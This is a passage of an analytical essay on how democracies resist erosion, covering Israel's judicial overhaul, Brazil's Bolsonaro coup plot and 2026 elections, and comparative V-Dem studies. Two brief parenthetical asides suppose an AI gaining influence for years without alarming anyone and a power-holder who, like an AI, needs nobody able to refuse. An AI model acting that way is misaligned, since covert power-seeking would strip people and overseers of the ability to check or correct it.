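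All 11 judges heard petitions against the law in June 2026. JNS's *Israeli High Court hears petitions against law reshaping judicial selection committee* reports that Justice Ofer Grosskopf asked why the Bar Association should lose its seats on the committee over alleged corruption. He suggested that, by the same logic, politicians should lose their seats over corruption among politicians. The Knesset's lawyer answered that because the court decides so many public disputes, elected officials should have more say in choosing its judges.

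In July 2026 the Knesset also passed a law that lets ministers disregard the attorney general's opinions and hire private lawyers to represent them in court. It was due to take effect in January 2027. Gur Bligh, a legal adviser to the Knesset, said its purpose was to avoid giving one person so much power, as ynet's *ישיר מהכנסת* reports. The attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara, was also responsible for prosecuting Netanyahu, which made his government's interest in weakening her office look less impartial. (In November 2026 judges advised dropping key charges or reaching a deal.)

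| Part of the 2023 plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coalition control of judicial appointments | Suspended in March 2023; a milder law passed in March 2025; the Knesset has begun to repeal it |
| Override of rulings and immunity for Basic Laws | Never enacted |
| End of reasonableness review for ministers | Passed in July 2023; the Supreme Court struck it down in January 2024 |
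| Freedom to ignore government lawyers | Passed in July 2026, to take effect in January 2027; the Knesset has begun to repeal it |

As in Sri Lanka, the government failed with a sudden move but later got part of what it wanted by proceeding more quietly. Passing the laws of 2025 and 2026 separately probably helped, but the appointments law was also more moderate, and many of the people who had marched in 2023 were exhausted, serving in the military, or protesting about the hostages instead.

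### The 2026 election and the repeal bills

Netanyahu's bloc lost its majority in the election of 27 October 2026. It won 53 seats, an opposition bloc led by the former army chief Gadi Eisenkot won 48, and Arab-led parties won 19, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026 Live Updates* (2026). Turnout was 77.7%. Most Israelis held the government responsible for failing to prevent the attack of 7 October 2023, and three years of war had followed, so the result shouldn't be read mainly as a verdict on the overhaul.

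The new majority began work on repeal before it had formed a government. On 17 November it elected one of Eisenkot's allies as speaker, which gave it control of the agenda, as Fakti's *The Knesset Takes a Step Toward Repealing Netanyahu’s Reform* explains. Late on 30 November the bill to repeal the 2025 appointments law passed its first reading by 60 votes to 43, and early the next morning the bill to repeal the attorney-general law passed its first reading by 53 to 35. Both still need second and third readings.

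Levin demanded that the Knesset's legal adviser treat the procedure as invalid, because the committees hadn't heard him or the outgoing government. Arab 48's *الكنيست يصادق بالقراءة الأولى على إلغاء قانون تسييس لجنة تعيين القضاة* (2026) notes that his complaint could become the basis for petitions to the Supreme Court. Opponents of the repeal would then be asking the judges to review an amendment to a Basic Law, a kind of review that Levin's 2023 plan would have forbidden.

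Levin has a point about the hurry, since an outgoing government is still entitled to a hearing and Eisenkot's allies complained when the previous majority rushed its own bills. But the repeal would restore the earlier arrangement, under which no coalition can choose Supreme Court judges alone, so the new majority would give up some power over appointments if it took office. Sa'ar has warned that if it repeals such moderate changes, much more radical ones will follow. He may be right, because a later coalition could undo the repeal with an ordinary majority.

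### The citizens the movement left out

About a fifth of Israel's citizens are Arab, and many of them identify as Palestinian. Arab citizens mostly stayed away from the 2023 protests. In a poll by the Israel Democracy Institute, 93% of Arab respondents said they hadn't attended any. Few Arabs spoke at the demonstrations, and organizers seldom held them in Arab towns. This is a serious objection to describing the movement as a general defence of democracy.

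Many Arab citizens saw the overhaul as more of the same from a state that already discriminated against them. Others asked where the Jewish crowds had been in 2018, when the Knesset passed a law defining Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people, or why so few Jews protested about murders in Arab towns. The organizers alienated Arab citizens further by focusing on procedure. They avoided discussing the occupation and inequality between Jews and Arabs because these subjects would have divided the people they wanted to unite.

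The objection grew stronger after October 2023. Police refused to permit anti-war demonstrations in two Arab cities, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal. The authorities investigated hundreds of people, mostly Arab citizens, over what they had said or posted, and conditions for Palestinian prisoners deteriorated sharply. The movement that had protested for the court's independence did little about any of this. In polls by Reichman University, the share of respondents who supported free speech even for people who speak against the state fell from 67% in July 2023 to 54% in November.

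One reply is that the movement's narrow aims made it strong. Pilots and Likud-voting union members gave it much of its leverage, and many of them would probably have left if the speakers had demanded an end to the occupation. A court that can overrule the government is also worth something to a minority, even if it often disappoints them. And people tend to accept restrictions in wartime, so the fall in support for free speech doesn't show that a broader movement would have held up better. I think this reply explains the silence about the occupation better than it explains the near-absence of Arab speakers, since organizers could have invited them without agreeing on everything.

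As of 2026, Eisenkot's bloc has five fewer seats than Netanyahu's, so it can repeal the laws only with Arab members' support. Ahmad Tibi of the Joint List, the larger of the two Arab-led groups, co-sponsored the appointments bill, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Bill to repeal Judicial Selection Committee changes passes first reading*. Khaleej Times' *Israel parliament passes key step to overturn Netanyahu's judicial reform* (2026) reports that Arab citizens voted in record numbers out of anger at Netanyahu's government. Their votes now matter to the court's defenders much as the Tamil party's 16 seats mattered in Sri Lanka.

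Some of those defenders still don't want to govern with Arab support. On 2 December Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister in Eisenkot's bloc, refused to back a minority government that depended on the Joint List. The next morning, the other six members of his party broke with him and began their own talks with Eisenkot (Rosenberg, *Build your own coalition*, 2026). Two members of the bloc had also said they wouldn't vote for a government that relied on Arab parties and excluded the ultra-Orthodox (Khaleej Times, *Israel's Eisenkot courts ultra-Orthodox parties, again rejects Netanyahu's hand*, 2026). Netanyahu, still caretaker prime minister, called for mass protests against a government with Arab backing, and about 2,000 people gathered outside the Knesset.

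Eisenkot was therefore also negotiating with United Torah Judaism, an ultra-Orthodox party that wants to keep seminary students exempt from military service. He had ruled out such exemptions during the campaign. The Straits Times' *Gadi Eisenkot on cusp of new Israel government after torpedo attempt backfires* reported progress on 3 December but no agreement. His deadline was 6 December, with a possible 14-day extension. If he fails, Herzog can ask someone else, including Netanyahu, to form a government.

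## How judges, politicians and generals in Brazil declined to go along with Bolsonaro

In December 2022, after losing an election, President Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain, discussed his options with the heads of the armed forces. The commanders of the army and the air force told him they wouldn't help him stay in office. Their refusal was probably the one that mattered most in Brazil. Unlike Israel's reservists, who announced publicly that they would stop serving, the commanders refused in private, and the public learned the details more than a year later.

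That episode was a different kind of threat from the four years before it, though people often tell them as one story. From 2019 to 2022, Bolsonaro pressured the courts, the press and the voting system gradually, in public and mostly by lawful means. After his defeat, he and a small circle secretly planned something that closely resembled a coup. Voters ended the first threat, and the second failed mainly because people he needed refused to help.

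### Four years of pressure

Bolsonaro captured much less of the state than PiS did in Poland. He appointed only two of the Supreme Court's 11 judges, both to fill vacancies, and he never had a reliable majority in Congress. He mostly tried to discredit or intimidate the institutions that could check him. In September 2021 he told a crowd that he would no longer obey rulings by Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court judge who was investigating his supporters, but he backed down two days later. He also regularly insulted journalists. By 2020 more than 6,000 members of the military held civilian government jobs, about twice as many as in 2018. In March 2021 he dismissed his defence minister, and the heads of the army, navy and air force left the next day.

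Bolsonaro attacked the voting system more persistently than anything else. Brazilians vote on electronic machines that don't print a record of each vote, and he claimed without evidence that fraud had denied him an outright win in the first round in 2018. He wanted a printed record that voters could check, which was reasonable, since many election experts recommend paper records. Congress had passed a law requiring them in 2015, but the Supreme Court struck it down to protect the secrecy of the ballot.

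He also had some reason to complain about judges. In 2020 Moraes stopped him from appointing a family friend to run the federal police. In 2021 the Supreme Court annulled the corruption convictions of his strongest rival, the former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, on procedural grounds. But Bolsonaro kept suggesting that he could lose only through fraud, and a better audit trail wouldn't have changed that.

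V-Dem treats these years as the decline phase of Brazil's U-turn. Godoy and Perovano (2026) add in *Brazil in the V-Dem Democracy Report 2026* that the decline did not structurally damage the integrity of elections. So Brazil's opposition, like Poland's, could still rely on votes being counted honestly.

### A Congress he could bargain with but didn't control

On 10 August 2021 the lower house voted on a constitutional amendment, backed by Bolsonaro, to introduce printed votes. That morning, armoured vehicles had driven past Congress and the presidential palace in an unusual military parade. The amendment got 229 votes in favour and 218 against, but it needed 308 to pass. The high threshold for amending the constitution probably did more to stop Bolsonaro than any broad opposition to printed votes.

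Congress was otherwise an unreliable check. From 2020 Bolsonaro relied on the Centrão, a loose group of centre and right-wing parties that trade their support for posts and spending. Successive speakers of the lower house left more than 100 petitions for his impeachment without a vote. In July 2022, less than three months before the election, Congress passed a constitutional amendment that provided more than 41 billion reais for larger welfare payments and other benefits. The Supreme Court struck the amendment down only in August 2024, long after the election, according to Veja's *Bolsonaro foi alvo de ação semelhante à que mira chapa Lula-Alckmin* (2026), and let people keep the money they had received in good faith.

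### The night of 30 October 2022

Lula won the runoff by 50.9% to 49.1%, a margin of about 2.1 million votes. His running mate, Geraldo Alckmin, was a conservative former governor who had run against him in 2006, and their alliance made it easier for people who disliked Lula's Workers' Party to vote for him. Bolsonaro's record also hurt him, since almost 700,000 Brazilians had died of COVID-19, which he had repeatedly played down, and food prices had risen steeply. As in Poland, nobody can say how many people voted to protect democracy and how many were simply unhappy with the government.

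The Superior Electoral Court runs Brazil's elections and judges disputes about them. Moraes was its president in 2022. On the day of the runoff, highway police stopped buses carrying voters, especially in the north-east, where Lula was strongest, and Moraes ordered them to end the operation. Voting closed at 5 p.m., and the court announced the winner before 8 p.m. The quick announcement left Bolsonaro little time to claim victory or dispute a partial count, and the whole country learned the result at the same time.

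Several of Bolsonaro's most important allies accepted his defeat that evening. The speaker of the lower house, Arthur Lira, who had campaigned for him, said nobody should contest the will of the majority. Lira and others also had a practical reason to accept the result, because calling the voting machines fraudulent would have cast doubt on their own side's victories. Bolsonaro's Liberal Party had just won the most seats in the lower house on the same machines, and his former minister Tarcísio de Freitas had won the governorship of São Paulo on them that day.

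The United States was among the first countries to recognize Lula's victory (Fellet and Prazeres, 2026, *Por que Lula acusa Trump de tentar interferir na eleição*), and other governments followed within hours. In July 2022, before the election, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, had come to Brasília and urged the region's defence ministers to keep their forces under firm civilian control. An officer who considered helping Bolsonaro therefore had reason to expect that Brazil would be isolated afterwards.

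Bolsonaro said nothing for almost two days. He then spoke for about two minutes without conceding, but his chief of staff announced that the handover would begin. Truck drivers blocked roads, and supporters camped outside army bases to ask for military intervention. In late November the Liberal Party asked the electoral court to discard the runoff votes from about 280,000 older machines. Moraes pointed out that voters had used the same machines in the first round, when the party had done well, and told it to include those votes in its complaint. It didn't, so he rejected the request and fined the party and its allies 22.9 million reais.

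### What the commanders testified

Most of what the public knows about the military's role comes from testimony that the army and air force commanders gave to police in 2024 and to the Supreme Court in May 2025. General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, who led the army, said that in December 2022 Bolsonaro and his defence minister showed the commanders drafts of a decree that would have declared a state of emergency and created a body to review the election. Freire Gomes said he told Bolsonaro that the army wouldn't act outside the constitution and that the president could face legal consequences.

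The air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, testified that the defence minister brought a draft to a meeting on 14 December. Baptista Junior said he asked whether it meant that the elected president wouldn't take office, and that when the minister didn't answer, he refused to accept the document and left. He also testified that Freire Gomes had calmly told Bolsonaro, at another meeting, that he would have to arrest him if he went ahead. Freire Gomes denied saying this. Both men said the navy's commander, Almir Garnier, was willing to support Bolsonaro, which Garnier denied.

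Baptista Junior told the police that the coup would probably have gone ahead if Freire Gomes had agreed to it. That seems plausible, because the army is much larger than the navy and air force and has troops across the country. It also shows how few people had to cooperate to stop the plan. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 opponents had to act together without knowing one another's intentions. Here the people who had to decide could ask each other, or were in the same room. (This kind of refusal protects a country only while a power-holder needs people who can say no, as an AI might not.)

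The commanders' resistance had limits. They let the camps outside their bases stay, and in November all three had signed a statement that defended peaceful protest and criticized officials who restricted it. None of them told the public about the decree. They may have refused out of principle, or because they thought the plan would fail. By December, Congress, foreign governments and most of Bolsonaro's political allies had accepted the result, so a general who joined him would have taken a large risk for a president with little support. The earlier refusals probably made the later ones easier, but we can't tell from the testimony how much.

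Walter Braga Netto, a retired general who had been Bolsonaro's running mate, sent messages calling Freire Gomes a coward for refusing and encouraging attacks on Baptista Junior, but neither commander changed his decision.

### The riot came after the transfer of power

Lula took office on 1 January 2023. A week later, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters broke into Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace in Brasília. Many hoped the disorder would make the army step in. Bolsonaro was in Florida. Lula put the capital's police under federal control, and they cleared the buildings within hours. The army didn't join the rioters, but that night soldiers kept police out of the camp at army headquarters, where many rioters had gone. Two weeks later Lula dismissed the new head of the army.

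The riot resembled a coup, and it prompted some of Bolsonaro's allies to join his opponents. The next day, state governors, including some who had supported him, walked with Lula and the judges to the damaged Supreme Court. But by then voters had already removed Bolsonaro and the commanders had turned him down, so the riot can't explain how Brazilians stopped him. It probably helps explain why prosecutors and judges pursued him so hard afterwards.

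### The ban and the trial

In June 2023 the electoral court voted five to two to bar Bolsonaro from running for office for eight years, counted from the 2022 election. The case concerned a July 2022 meeting where he told foreign ambassadors, without evidence, that Brazil's voting system was unsafe. The court found that he had abused political power and misused the media, according to Veja. His lawyers called the meeting an ordinary act of government and said he had a right to criticize the system. The majority objected that he had used the presidential residence and state television to spread false claims that served his own campaign.

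On 11 September 2025, a panel of five Supreme Court judges voted four to one to convict Bolsonaro over the plan to overturn the election result, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. The charges included attempting a coup, attempting to abolish democratic rule by violence or serious threat, and leading an armed criminal organization. The panel also convicted seven others, including Braga Netto and Garnier.

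The prosecution's evidence didn't depend only on the two commanders:

- Bolsonaro's former aide Mauro Cid made a plea deal and described the meetings about the decree.
- Police found a similar draft at the home of Bolsonaro's former justice minister.
- A video of a cabinet meeting in July 2022 showed ministers discussing how to act before the election.
- A general had printed a plan at the presidential palace to kill Lula, Alckmin and Moraes. He later admitted writing it but said it was only a record of his thoughts.

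Bolsonaro denied planning a coup. He acknowledged discussing emergency measures with the commanders, but said they were constitutional and that he had dropped them. His lawyers argued that he had never signed a decree or ordered troops to move, and that Cid had changed his story several times. Judge Luiz Fux, who dissented, agreed that the evidence didn't prove a crime by Bolsonaro. He also thought a lower court should have heard the case, since Bolsonaro was no longer president.

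Brazilian law makes attempting a coup a crime because judges can seldom punish one that has succeeded, which weakens the argument that nothing had happened yet. Bolsonaro had signed that law himself in 2021. The judges still had to decide when discussion became an attempt, and because Cid had changed his story, they had good reason to look for other evidence. The commanders' testimony was especially valuable because Bolsonaro had appointed both men, and they described what they had personally seen and refused.

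### Did the Supreme Court go too far?

Many Brazilians think the court damaged democracy while defending it. In March 2019 the court's president opened an investigation into threats against the judges and false news about them, without a request from prosecutors, and chose Moraes to run it. The judges were investigating attacks on themselves. The next month Moraes ordered a magazine to remove an article about the court's president, though he reversed the order within days. The full court approved the investigation in 2020 by ten votes to one, and it was still open more than six years after it began.

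Moraes used this inquiry and related ones to suspend social media accounts, often through sealed orders. In August 2022 he authorized searches of eight businessmen over messages in a private group, in which one had written that he would prefer a coup to Lula's return. In 2024 he blocked the social network X across Brazil for more than a month because it had ignored his orders and had no legal representative in the country. He also directed the case against Bolsonaro, although prosecutors said the plotters had planned to kill him. Two other judges on the panel were Lula's former lawyer, Cristiano Zanin, and his former justice minister, Flávio Dino. In a separate case, the court sentenced a hairdresser to 14 years for her part in the riot, during which she wrote on a statue in lipstick.

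The court's defenders reply that the ordinary means had failed. Augusto Aras, the prosecutor-general whom Bolsonaro appointed in 2019, rarely acted against him. The speakers of the lower house ignored the impeachment petitions, and social media companies were slow to remove calls for violence. If the judges had waited for a prosecutor, perhaps nobody would have investigated the people organizing against the election. The wider court also approved many of Moraes's decisions, so he wasn't acting alone.

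This reply is strong for 2022, when the president was attacking the election and the prosecutor-general was doing little. It is weaker for March 2019, because Bolsonaro had been in office for only ten weeks and the prosecutor-general, whom he hadn't appointed, tried to close the investigation. It is also weaker after 2023, when Bolsonaro was out of power and prosecutors were willing to act. Godoy and Perovano call the change in the limits on the court's power silent but dangerous, and ask whether the judges will give up these methods or keep them available as a political resource. A future majority on the court could use the methods against different people.

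### Pressure from Washington

In July 2025, US President Donald Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods and called Bolsonaro's trial a witch hunt. His government then imposed financial sanctions on Moraes. The judges still convicted Bolsonaro six weeks later. The United States removed the extra tariff from coffee, beef and some other foods in November and lifted the sanctions on Moraes in December.

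The pressure seems to have helped Lula. KJZZ's *Brazil's left-wing President Lula elected for fourth term* (2026) notes that his approval rating rose after he stood up to Trump, though more people still disapproved than approved of him when the 2026 campaign began. Foreign threats can give a government a patriotic argument, just as EU fines let PiS accuse Brussels of blackmail. By September 2026 Lula's government was accusing Washington of interfering in the election, four years after Washington helped secure his victory by recognizing it quickly.

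### The election of October 2026

Jair Bolsonaro couldn't run, so his eldest son, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, ran for the Liberal Party and promised to pardon him. Flávio led Lula in the first round on 4 October by 47.03% to 45.16%, according to Correio Braziliense's *TSE nunca cassou chapa presidencial eleita; relembre casos anteriores* (2026). Lula won the second round on 25 October by 51.79% to 48.21%, becoming the first candidate to win from second place since Brazil restored direct presidential elections in 1989. Abstention fell from 21% to 19% between the rounds, as Hindustan Times' *Bolsonaro refuses to accept Lula's victory, seeks annulment of Brazil election* reports.

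Flávio Bolsonaro, who lost, had a real grievance about election day. Lula's campaign had asked for more voting time because some cities had cut bus services, and Flávio's had asked for more time in places affected by heavy rain. At 5.01 p.m., a minute after voting was due to end, Zanin ordered polling stations to stay open until seven. Those that had already closed didn't reopen, according to MercoPress' *A judge appointed by Jair Bolsonaro rejects his son’s case* (2026). Público's *Flávio Bolsonaro rechaza los resultados electorales en Brasil* (2026) reports that electoral officials admitted the order had caused difficulties and said nothing like it had happened before.

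The extension was a poor way to run an election, and Lula's former lawyer was the wrong person to decide on it. But it can't have changed the result. Machines recorded 34,393 votes after 5 p.m., according to electoral court figures in O Dia's *Após fuga do Brasil, Flávio diz não se arrepender de nada* (2026). Lula won by about 4.4 million votes, so even if every late vote had gone to him, they would account for less than 1% of his lead. Kassio Nunes Marques, the electoral court's president and a Jair Bolsonaro appointee to the Supreme Court, also said the extension hadn't changed the outcome.

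Flávio refused to concede and said he would ask for an annulment. The Liberal Party recognized the result the next day, though it wanted answers about the vote (KJZZ, *Bolsonaro's party accepts Brazil election defeat, but he refuses to concede*, 2026). Centrão parties that had rushed to support Flávio after the first round congratulated Lula just as quickly (Folha de Pernambuco, *Centrão reconhece vitória de Lula e isola Flávio Bolsonaro*, 2026). Tarcísio de Freitas first echoed Flávio's complaint about the voting hours, then said it was right to respect the result and move on (Jovem Pan, *Quais aliados de Flávio já reconheceram a vitória de Lula*). *TSE admite ação do Novo contra Lula e Alckmin* (Rios, 2026) counts 27 parties that accepted Lula's victory.

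Politicians had victories of their own to protect. Supreme Court judge Gilmar Mendes pointed out that the Liberal Party had won the largest groups in both houses of Congress and six governorships on the same voting machines as the presidential election. He is not a neutral witness, but he also cited 179 observers from the Organization of American States, who found that the official results matched what they had seen (The Rio Times' *Brazil Justice Rejects Election Fraud Claims* (2026)).

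The US government's reaction was divided this time. Trump said that the election "looked like another rigged election", but his own embassy in Brasília reported that Lula's victory was definitive, according to *Embaixada dos EUA em Brasília destacou em relatório vitória 'definitiva' de Lula* (Alves, 2026). Lula's position held without Trump's endorsement. But Lula was already in office in 2026 and didn't need anyone to hand over power, so foreign recognition may still have been important in 2022.

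### A losing candidate in Florida

The day after the runoff, Flávio received an order from Moraes to surrender his passports and stay in Brazil. Police were investigating him and a lawyer, a close friend, over suspected money laundering through betting companies. Both men deny wrongdoing. On 27 October Flávio crossed into Argentina, and the next day he landed near Miami. In a letter he called himself "president-elect", then changed the wording to "leader". He told Reuters that he doubted his legal challenges would succeed (Magalhaes, 2026, *Brazil’s Bolsonaro shrugs off fugitive label, eyes future Brazil presidential bid*). In a Quaest poll, 62% of Brazilians disapproved of his departure.

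Flávio says that the judges began persecuting him seven minutes after the announcement of the result. The timing makes it easy to see why his supporters believe him, but this time Moraes hadn't started the inquiry. The federal police had asked for the restrictions, and the prosecutor-general's office supported them. The police were also more cautious than Moraes, saying that the trip alone didn't amount to flight or justify an immediate arrest (The Rio Times' *Judge Backs Passport Ban on Bolsonaro’s Son* (2026)). On 30 November, four judges, including Zanin and Dino, unanimously kept his passports cancelled. Prosecutors hadn't announced any charges in that inquiry, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Court Keeps Senator’s Passports Void* (2026).

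A separate prosecution for slander is harder to defend. In January 2026 Flávio wrote online that someone would inform on Lula, and linked this to drug trafficking, support for terrorists and rigged elections. Prosecutors charged him in November, and Moraes is directing the case (The Rio Times' *Brazil Court Serves Flávio Bolsonaro Online* (2026)). The accusation was serious and he offered no proof, but politicians in many democracies say such things about each other. If judges punish the leader of the opposition for it, they will strengthen the argument that they restrict political speech.

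Lula faces legal challenges too. On 5 November the electoral court agreed to consider a complaint by the small Novo party about 35 decrees and provisional measures from 2026 that created or expanded benefits. The complaint resembles the one against Bolsonaro's spending in 2022 and deserves a serious answer. The court has also accepted a complaint from Flávio about government advertising. It has never removed a winning president, and experts interviewed for *O que diz a ação no TSE que pede cassação da chapa* (Prazeres 2026) thought it unlikely to do so now.

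### How durable is a win by 3.6 points?

The Bolsonaros' vote hardly suffered from the coup plot, the ban or the conviction.

| Runoff | Workers' Party candidate | Bolsonaro candidate | Winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Fernando Haddad, 47.0 million (44.9%) | Jair, 57.8 million (55.1%) | 10.8 million |
| 2022 | Lula, 60.3 million (50.9%) | Jair, 58.2 million (49.1%) | 2.1 million |
| 2026 | Lula, 64.2 million (51.8%) | Flávio, 59.8 million (48.2%) | 4.4 million |

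Flávio won about 1.6 million more votes than his father had in 2022. If roughly 2.2 million of Lula's voters had switched to Flávio, he would have become president, and he had promised to pardon his father, who had been convicted of trying to overturn the 2022 election. The trial's practical effect so depended on a close vote a year later.

Many people who voted for Flávio worried about crime and the cost of living, and he presented himself as more moderate than his father, so most of them weren't necessarily endorsing a coup. Their reasons matter less to whether the outcome lasts, since a pardon would have followed either way. The political scientist Jairo Nicolau told the US broadcaster NPR that belonging to a tribe now mattered more to Brazilians than their views on policy. If he is right, new evidence about the plot is unlikely to change many votes.

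The politicians' behaviour is more encouraging than the margin. In 2022 the Liberal Party went to court to cancel votes, but in 2026 it accepted defeat within a day. Its leaders may have learned from the convictions that contesting an election is dangerous. Or they may have decided that their gains in Congress were worth more than a hopeless fight for Flávio. If so, they might behave differently after an election that went badly for them at every level.

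The 2026 election also didn't test the armed forces again. Flávio was in opposition and had no authority over them, while his father had remained commander-in-chief for two months after losing. Nobody knows what the current commanders would do if a defeated president brought them a decree.

Lula begins his new term on 5 January 2027 with a hostile Congress. The Senate can remove Supreme Court judges by a two-thirds vote, and many on the right want to start with Moraes. Flávio says he will run again. A conviction for money laundering could keep him off the ballot, but the 2026 result suggests another candidate would win most of his votes.

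## What studies of many countries find

In Sri Lanka, Poland, Israel and Brazil, opponents got at least some of what they wanted. To learn whether court rulings, protests and party alliances make a difference, researchers also have to study countries where democracy broke down, because opponents there may have done the same things. For example, if judges resisted in nine out of ten successes and also in nine out of ten failures, those figures would give no reason to think that their resistance helped.

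### How often democracy survives a decline

A 2025 policy brief from the V-Dem Institute counts 64 autocratization episodes that began in democracies between 1994 and 2023. Of the 49 with a known outcome, 41 (84%) ended in breakdown, meaning that V-Dem came to classify the country as an autocracy. *Unity makes strength* (Panzano and Tomini, 2026) covers 69 episodes from 2000 to 2023 and finds breakdown in only 26 (38%).

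Both studies use V-Dem's scores, so most of the gap probably comes from the counting rules. Panzano and Tomini halved the usual threshold for an episode, from a total fall of 0.1 to 0.05, to avoid missing declines that opponents had stopped early. They also count a democracy as surviving if it was still in decline at the end of 2023 but hadn't yet broken down. With the usual threshold, they find 52 episodes, 25 of them without breakdown, and only seven of those 25 had ended.

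The first three rows of this table come from Panzano and Tomini's figures and the last from V-Dem's.

| Counting rule | Episodes | Democracy survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls of 0.05 or more; unfinished declines count as survival | 69 | 43 | 62% |
| Falls of 0.1 or more; unfinished declines count as survival | 52 | 25 | 48% |
| Falls of 0.1 or more; unfinished declines without breakdown left out | 34 | 7 | 21% |
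| The same rule, from 1994 | 49 | 8 | 16% |

The lower figures somewhat understate how often democracies survive, because they count a breakdown as soon as it happens but a survival only once the decline is over. V-Dem left out 15 democracies that were still declining at the end of 2023. The survival rate since 1994 will be 36% if all 15 survive and 13% if none do.

The higher figures are too optimistic because some unfinished declines end in democratic breakdown. In 2023, democracy in Indonesia and Mexico was still declining but had not broken down. Nord and colleagues now classify both countries as having been electoral autocracies since 2024.

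Israel doesn't appear in any of these rows. Its electoral score fell from 0.76 to 0.72 between 2009 and 2023, which is too little even for the lower threshold. The United States' score fell from 0.91 to 0.85 under Donald Trump's first administration, which meets only Panzano and Tomini's lower threshold. However, the V-Dem Institute also lists the country as a recent survivor in its brief.

### Which kinds of resistance go with survival

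Panzano and Tomini took their evidence of resistance from the Democratic Erosion Event Dataset, in which experts record events month by month from press reports. They sorted the events into five kinds:

- institutional resistance, by judges or civil servants
- political resistance, which means opposition alliances, action in parliament or divisions within the ruling party
- peaceful protest
- violent protest
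- pressure from abroad in support of democracy

They then used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of resistance. Each kind of resistance is either mostly present or mostly absent in an episode, which gives 32 possible combinations. The researchers check how consistently democracy survived under each one and keep those above a cut-off. They then simplify the description of what remains. For example, if democracies with resisting judges, resisting parties and peaceful protest tend to survive with or without violent protest, the researchers drop violent protest from the description.

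A combination that remains at the end is called *sufficient*, because democracy usually survives where it is present. A condition would be *necessary* if democracy never survived without it. The analysis produced four patterns of survival:

| Panzano and Tomini's name | Present | Absent | Survivals | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rebel alliance | Institutional resistance and peaceful protest, with either political resistance or foreign pressure | | 20 | Poland |
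| The institutional shield | Institutional resistance | Political resistance, peaceful protest, foreign pressure | 2 | Peru |
| Politics strikes back | Political resistance | Institutional resistance, violent protest | 15 | South Korea |
| Default pluralism | | Violent protest, foreign pressure | About 5 that fit no other pattern | Moldova |

Together the patterns cover 42 of the 43 survivals. No condition was necessary, since some democracies survived without resistance from judges, some without protest and some without foreign help. The absence of violent protest came closest to being necessary, but this means little because most episodes had no violent protest, whether or not democracy survived.

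Poland and Brazil both fit the first pattern, so the combination that seemed to matter there also appears in a wider sample. Panzano and Tomini kept finding something close to this pattern when they left out unfinished declines, went back to the usual threshold or switched to newer data, while the other three held up less well.

The evidence for these patterns is weaker than the word "sufficient" suggests. Together, the four patterns have a consistency of 0.655, while researchers who use this method usually require at least 0.75. Consistency here is roughly the share of matching episodes in which democracy survived, with closer matches counting for more. But democracy survived in 62% of all 69 episodes, so predicting survival every time would have been almost as accurate. The first pattern may do better than the four together, but the overall figure gives little reason to think that these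 kinds of resistance reliably save a democracy.

The measurements are also rough. A single recorded event is enough to count a kind of resistance as present, so one court ruling in eight years counts about as much as a long campaign by judges. Panzano and Tomini defend this by pointing out that one event, such as a successful impeachment, can be decisive. They also treat events after a breakdown the same as events before it. To measure divisions within the ruling party, they use experts' ratings of how much its leaders disagree, and they set the threshold for resistance below the median. More than half of the episodes therefore probably count as having political resistance even if nobody in the ruling party did anything.

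The results also change with the cut-off for consistency, and they fit less well in Asia and the Pacific, in sub-Saharan Africa, in very poor countries, and where courts and civil liberties were already weak. This last finding makes cause and effect harder to establish, because judges resist more easily where courts are already strong, and strong courts may also protect democracy in other ways. Some of the apparent effect of resistance could therefore come from having started with a stronger democracy.

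### Weak rulers and less divided societies

About five democracies survived without much resistance. In Iceland the decline was so slight that Panzano and Tomini think it may be a measurement error. In Moldova, leaders seem to have wanted more power than they could get. The political scientist Lucan Way calls this "pluralism by default". A ruler may lack the organization to rig an election, the authority to censor the press or the means to keep his allies in line, so some competition continues even though nobody has organized to defend it.

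In *Democracy's Surprising Resilience*, Levitsky and Way (2023) extend the idea to the democracies that emerged between 1975 and 2000. Most of these democracies have outlived the international conditions that helped create them. Levitsky and Way attribute this to economic development, urbanization and the difficulty of making authoritarian rule last.

Weakness probably helps explain the four successes too. Sirisena never found 113 votes for his prime minister, and Bolsonaro never had a reliable majority in Congress. Law and Justice controlled the Polish parliament but was well short of the votes to change the constitution. Their opponents deserve credit, but they might have lost to stronger leaders. (An AI that could gain influence for years without alarming anyone would presumably not fail through disorganization, so this kind of luck is a poor thing to rely on.)

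How divided a country is before anyone tries to take more power may also matter. *Autocratic Counterfactuals* (van Lit, 2026) compared 50 episodes of democratic decline under elected leaders with countries that closely resembled them but didn't decline. Each of its 21 comparisons isolated one factor by keeping the others as similar as possible. Lower ideological polarization consistently reduced the odds that a decline would begin. No single formal institution had a comparable effect, either through its powers on paper or through how it worked in practice.

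This fits the theory that voters tolerate abuses when they dislike the alternative more. But van Lit studied how declines begin, so his results don't show that courts are useless once a decline is under way. He also tested institutions one at a time, and a court might matter only when there is also a free press or a strong opposition. Finding no effect among 50 episodes also isn't strong evidence that there is none.

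### Three declines that stopped

The statistics don't show how different kinds of resistance combined. The three countries studied in *What halts democratic erosion*, South Korea, Benin and Ecuador, are more useful for that. Laebens and Lührmann chose them after excluding halted declines that were caused mainly by something other than a power grab, such as gang violence in Honduras or ethnic conflict in North Macedonia.

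South Korea had the clearest sequence. President Park Geun-hye's officials blacklisted artists and misused the intelligence services, but a corruption scandal did her more damage. By early November 2016 only 5% of South Koreans approved of her, and huge peaceful crowds gathered week after week. In December, 234 of the 300 members of parliament voted to impeach her. The motion needed 200 votes, and the opposition and independents had only about 172 seats, so dozens of her own party's members must have supported it. The Constitutional Court removed her in March 2017.

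Panzano and Tomini use Park's fall to illustrate "politics strikes back", a pattern in which judges and officials don't resist. The case is an odd fit, since judges made the final decision, and it shows that yes-or-no coding can obscure who did what.

In Benin, President Thomas Boni Yayi left office in 2016 at the end of his second and last permitted term. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa handed over to an ally, Lenín Moreno, in 2017. Moreno then turned against him, and a court convicted Correa of corruption in 2020. A clear constitutional term limit helped to end the leader's rule in Benin, and a former ally helped to end it in Ecuador. In South Korea, too, someone other than protesters or an independent court helped. But van Lit reads Laebens and Lührmann as finding that only civil society was pivotal in all three countries.

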